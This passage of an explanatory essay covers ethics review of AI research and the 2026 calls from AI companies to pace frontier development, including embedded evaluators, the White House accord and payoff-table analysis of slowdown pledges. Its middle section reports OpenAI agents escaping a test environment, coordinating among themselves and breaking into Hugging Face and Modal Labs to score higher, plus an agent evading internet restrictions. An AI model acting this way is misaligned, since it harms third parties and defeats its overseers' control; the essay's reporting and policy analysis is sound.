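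Suppose the team had received the money without a review and submitted its original study to NeurIPS 16 months later. The team answers on the checklist that it has discussed negative effects, and it includes a paragraph on misuse. A technical reviewer flags the Wi-Fi records. In July two ethics reviewers recommend that the team keep the records private, report errors separately for different groups of students, and release the model under a licence that forbids using it to remove anyone.

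| What could change | Stanford, before funding | NeurIPS, before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent dropouts instead of predicting them | Too late for this study |
| Data | No Wi-Fi records, and students can refuse | Records stay private, but the team has already used them |
| Test | Random choice of whom to call | Separate error rates for each group |
| Release | A promise of conditions on use | A licence with those conditions |

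The NeurIPS changes are useful, and the conference could refuse to publish the paper if the programme committee found a gross violation. The authors could then submit it elsewhere. But nobody can ask last year's students for permission in advance or randomise calls that advisers have already made.

The later review has one advantage, which follows from the Collingridge dilemma. By July the ethics reviewers can see, for example, that the model is wrong twice as often about students who commute, which the Stanford panel could only have guessed. This is a good argument for having both reviews, especially since the Stanford panel took only one to two weeks to comment.

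Neither procedure controls what a university does with the published method. A college that wanted to get rid of weak students could build its own version and ignore the licence.

### Generic statements

Critics of these procedures most often complain that researchers treat them as paperwork. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, by Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), describes how ethics approval in general has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites several studies in which AI researchers opted out of impact statements or wrote very little.

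Ashurst and colleagues reply that one year with little guidance was not a fair test of the statements. Authors had few incentives to write good ones, and the statements did not have to meet any particular standard. Even so, 75% of theory papers included at least some discussion, which was optional for them. *Atomist or Holist* (2022) adds that a statement can help lay readers understand a new technology, and that publishing one is a step towards accepting responsibility for that technology. By 2022 CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, also strongly encouraged authors to discuss the consequences of their work.

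The defenders are right that one year is too short. But NeurIPS ended the experiment before anyone could see whether statements would improve, and the checklist makes progress harder to measure because authors can now discuss harm anywhere in a paper. A short statement is not always a failure. For an author who proves a theorem about an algorithm's speed, writing "not applicable" may be more honest than speculating for 169 words about curing cancer.

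Researchers have also criticized Stanford's procedure. One engineer who had to reply to the panel several times said the last round felt like "busy work" because the panel's questions weren't going to change the design. Others wanted the panel to tell them how serious each risk was, since they could think of many and didn't know which ones mattered.

### Goals chosen before the review

Even Stanford's panel sees a proposal only after the researchers have chosen their goal and the grant programme has decided it wants to fund the work. The panel then looks for ways to reduce the harm, but doesn't ask whether the same $75,000 would do more good on another project. An ethics-first goal includes both a good to serve and limits to keep, and this procedure therefore handles the limits better.

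A funder could weigh possible benefits and harms while it is still choosing between projects. The National Science Foundation already requires applicants to describe how their work might benefit society. Stanford HAI suggests asking about possible harm in the same part of the application and adding reviewers who can judge the answers. Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, usually checked ethics after the scientific evaluation, as Stanford does. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, the check applied to every proposal considered for funding, which suggests that ethics review before funding can work on a much larger scale than one university.

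Some researchers don't want ethics panels to have more power over research goals. An engineer at Stanford worried that grants would come to depend on a combined score for scientific merit and social good. Another argued that a dangerous subject may need more research because it is dangerous. Bernstein and colleagues answer that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom, because a researcher the panel rejects can look for money elsewhere. That is true while only one programme at one university uses the procedure, but it becomes less true as more funders adopt it, as its designers hope they will. They acknowledge this and think the panel should publish the principles it applies.

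Most of the Stanford researchers were less worried. Of the 16 interviewed, 11 agreed to some extent that the panel should be able to reject an especially unethical proposal, though five of those 11 wanted it to try hard to reach an agreement first. An interviewee in medicine questioned whether the panel would face any consequences if a project it approved later did harm.

Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing research after it is finished as well as before it starts. For the dropout study, a retrospective review could check whether students had been free to refuse and whether any university had misused the model. Stanford plans a lighter version, in which researchers describe changes each year along with their ordinary grant report, which would at least show whether they had kept their promises.

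### Research outside both systems

The ESR covers only grants from participating programmes. Alternative funding protects academic freedom, but it also lets researchers avoid the review. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) found that 32 of 61 computer science professors at Stanford had at some time had a financial tie to a large technology company. Five had none, and the ties of the other 24 were unknown. The count includes past jobs as well as research money, so it doesn't show how much work avoids the panel, but it suggests that many professors would know whom to ask for other funding if the panel refused them.

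Ethics review at NeurIPS covers more industry research than Stanford's does. In 2020, 39% of the conference's accepted papers had at least one author from a company. But the conference's rules apply to a company only when it submits a paper, and frontier companies now publish less at such conferences. They can also release a model to millions of people without any outside review of the research behind it.

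Companies can set up their own reviews. Microsoft has had a research ethics programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as on study participants. A separate committee, Aether, advises its leaders on AI. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that other companies could copy Stanford by requiring a review before researchers get something they need, such as permission to hire. At a company that trains frontier models, computing time would probably work better, since no team can train a large model without it.

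A company's reviewers have a harder job than Stanford's, because their employer may lose a lot of money if they object. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced it was developing Taser-armed drones, although most of its AI ethics board had opposed even a limited trial. Most of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project. Later that year it announced a new board, which gives feedback on a limited number of products, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023).

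## The 2026 calls from inside AI companies to pace development

In 2026 some of the people who build frontier models asked for a slower pace, even though they expect AI to do enormous good. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has personal reasons to take seriously Andreessen's argument that delaying AI causes deaths. But he believes an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

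Amodei's position is based on the view that the risk of catastrophe depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. A single P(doom) would leave out the factors that matter most to him.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also broke into at least one other firm, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages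 and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries about a more capable group of agents with the same faults. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that many agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend, but only weak evidence for his timeline. Amodei also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

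Sam Altman told interviewers that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He had expected society to adapt as AI improved, but now said that companies might have to pace development to give society enough time to adapt.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the letter as a single sentence asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in a way that others can verify. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the letter doesn't ask anyone to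 slow down yet.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models. The count had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Google alone employs more than 100,000 people, so the count can't show what a typical employee thinks. But several signatories have the authority to change how their companies train models.

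OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes its statement that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, saying the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

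Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Altman's essay on the singularity, argues that governments and companies have to prepare a way to slow AI development in advance, because otherwise they will either fail to coordinate or use much worse methods. His argument fits the Collingridge dilemma, since they can prepare this option without knowing what will go wrong or committing to use it.

### Amodei's three steps

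Amodei went further in September and asked companies to slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly agents could behave. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
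2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step resembles bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes place their own staff inside a bank. Anthropic committed to it immediately, without waiting for its competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, alongside the third step, Amodei wants to tightly restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft.

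He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to allow time to write shared safety rules with independent audits. In autumn 2026, companies were still negotiating what auditors could see, so three years of practice would have been useful.

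Part 2 turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises its five elements as compulsory risk assessments, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models. The thresholds come closest to an ethics-first goal, because they would make safety a condition of developing more capable models. The other measures mostly check or delay companies that are still trying to build the most capable models they can.

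Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement by barring a new model from helping to build its successor for 60 to 90 days, while people study it. Suppose each new model halved the time needed to build the next one, from 120 days to 60, then 30, and so on. Without a wait, an endless series of models would be built within 240 days. A 90-day wait would allow at most four cycles a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, exempting safety work. That wait would allow 26 cycles a year, so it gives people some time to look for problems but would do little to contain an explosion in capability.

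### When a promise to slow down holds

The table presents the race that the Asilomar principles failed to prevent as a game between two companies, A and B. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each pair. If both companies race, they divide the market much as they would have anyway, but both face a greater risk of disaster.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
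| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more points by racing than by slowing down, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3 points each, although they would get 6 each if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is also what Axios calls the companies' situation. A promise to slow down doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

Suppose that evaluators catch a company that secretly races with probability *p*, and that the company then loses 5 points through fines and lost customers. This lowers the average payoff from racing by 5*p* points, so both companies do better by slowing down if *p* is above 40%. The penalty matters as much as the inspection, because the promise would still fail if evaluators found every breach but couldn't tell anyone.

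The companies could also punish each other for cheating. Suppose they face the same choice every quarter, and B will race from then on if it discovers that A has cheated. Each quarter has a 20% chance of being the last that matters, because somebody may gain an unbeatable lead. If both keep the promise, A can expect 30 points in total. If A cheats, it can expect about 29.8 if B finds out after a year, but 31.8 if B needs 15 months. A therefore does better by keeping the promise only if B would discover the cheating within a year.

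If AI is improving so fast that each quarter has a 50% chance of being the last, keeping the promise is worth 12 points. Cheating is worth 11 if B finds out after one quarter and 13.5 if B takes two. An annual audit would come too late, which is a good argument for permanent evaluators.

Verification can be more effective if companies fear their own models. Suppose the attack on Hugging Face convinces both companies that racing alone is worth only 5 points instead of 8. Each would then rather slow down if the other does, since slowing down together is worth 6, but would still race if the other races. A should slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. An evaluator who raised A's confidence from 50% to 90% would therefore lead A to slow down without imposing any penalty. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. If they do, evaluators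 might be nearly enough on their own, but if companies still see the payoffs in the first table, somebody has to punish breaches.

A third company outside the agreement can make it fail. If an outsider took so many customers that A and B got only 2 points each by slowing down together, they would be better off racing and getting 3 each. Amodei's second and third steps are meant to bring in outsiders. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

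Antitrust law makes the second step harder, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. By November, lawyers were advising AI companies on this risk, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination will need government support.

### What the companies did

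In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge of this kind from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the first payoff table, a company that slows down alone gets the worst score, which explains the temptation to drop the pledge. But the new rule makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

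OpenAI's largest slowdowns followed incidents. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a product that was almost ready to sell is the best evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety.

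Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting progress and that progress would still seem fast, so the launch didn't break his word. But it shows that "pacing" rules out little unless a company attaches a number to it.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic said in November that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei says that no incident caused the training delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't good enough by January. He calls six weeks "very substantial". That is fair relative to a three-month lead, since six weeks is nearly half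 of it, but it is at most an eighth of the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's first essay, but Google went on to release four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from its misuse, but the company can still use it internally to build a better one. Both sides of the joint statement on *AI 2027* recognised rapid improvement in secret as a danger.

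### The evaluators

Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators on the day Amodei published it. This supports Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies soon become more interested in it.

The details took longer to work out. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto their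 findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November and set out the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. For example, Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks on site examining OpenAI's own alignment tests.

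Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. He seems right, since a six-week study of alignment tests can find serious faults in them, but a rival can't use it to check whether OpenAI is keeping a promise to slow down for a year. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic hasn't fully delivered such access either, partly because any company has intellectual property to hide.

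Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would lower the chance of catching a breach. Evaluators also have a reason to soften their criticism, because the companies choose them and control their access. Nobody has settled how to pay for the work in the long run.

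### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign.

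The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- technical controls on its models, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an auditor who suits it. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

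The accord still makes outside evaluation a public commitment for Google, Meta and xAI, as well as for the two companies that had already promised it. The signatories accept that governments might later write its measures into law. But the accord may also have lowered the standard. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it cited the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

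### Calls for a halt

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their proposal goes further than the conditional prohibition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz asks what would change Amodei's mind. Amodei gives no test that Anthropic could fail. Even a hypothetical project to help tenants can have a set number of serious errors that would end it.

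Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If he would, his real objection is the difficulty of getting China to join, which a treaty with inspections could address. If he wouldn't, the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety have to justify going ahead without the argument about China. Mowshowitz finds little argument for that confidence in Part 2, and he thinks even the best current safety practice is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a race to the top may end in disaster for everyone, because a leading company also speeds up the rest of the field, as Amodei admits.

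### Objections to any slowdown

Trump dismissed Amodei's first essay within days. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* quotes him as saying that critics were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". In the second remark, Trump treats the United States and China like the two companies in the first payoff table. But that table is also the best argument for an agreement, since both sides would gain if each could check on the other. Even so, in September his government agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauds.

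Chinese commentary was hostile too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* cites the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. He might answer that a country with a safe lead can slow down without falling behind. But China has little reason to sign an agreement that makes its disadvantage permanent, so his third step probably needs to offer it something in return.

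Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He later praised the accord as "a significant positive step". He is right that a company can act alone, as Meta did, but each delay gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't copy it. His approach works better for faults that would embarrass the company selling the product than for risks that fall mostly on other people.

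### Commercial interest

Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to go public. TheWrap puts the company's target valuation at $2 trillion. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that investors were paying partly for Anthropic's reputation for safety and that the essay strengthened that reputation. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would delay going public because of safety concerns.

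Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change the course of a technology. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed Amodei wants to limit, and the leading company loses little if everyone has to slow down. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't be allowed to regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, distrusts the regulator as well. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei says nothing about how to keep officials honest once they can switch AI off, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

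Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have obeyed every federal rule. A company seeking protection might ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly supports both of Amodei's positions.

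These positions count against the charge that Amodei only wants to protect Anthropic's lead. A legal waiting period would bind Anthropic even when it was behind, whereas its voluntary delay came when, by Karpf's account, it was winning. This argument is weaker if Anthropic expects Congress to do nothing, because a company can then ask for strict laws without expecting to be bound by them.
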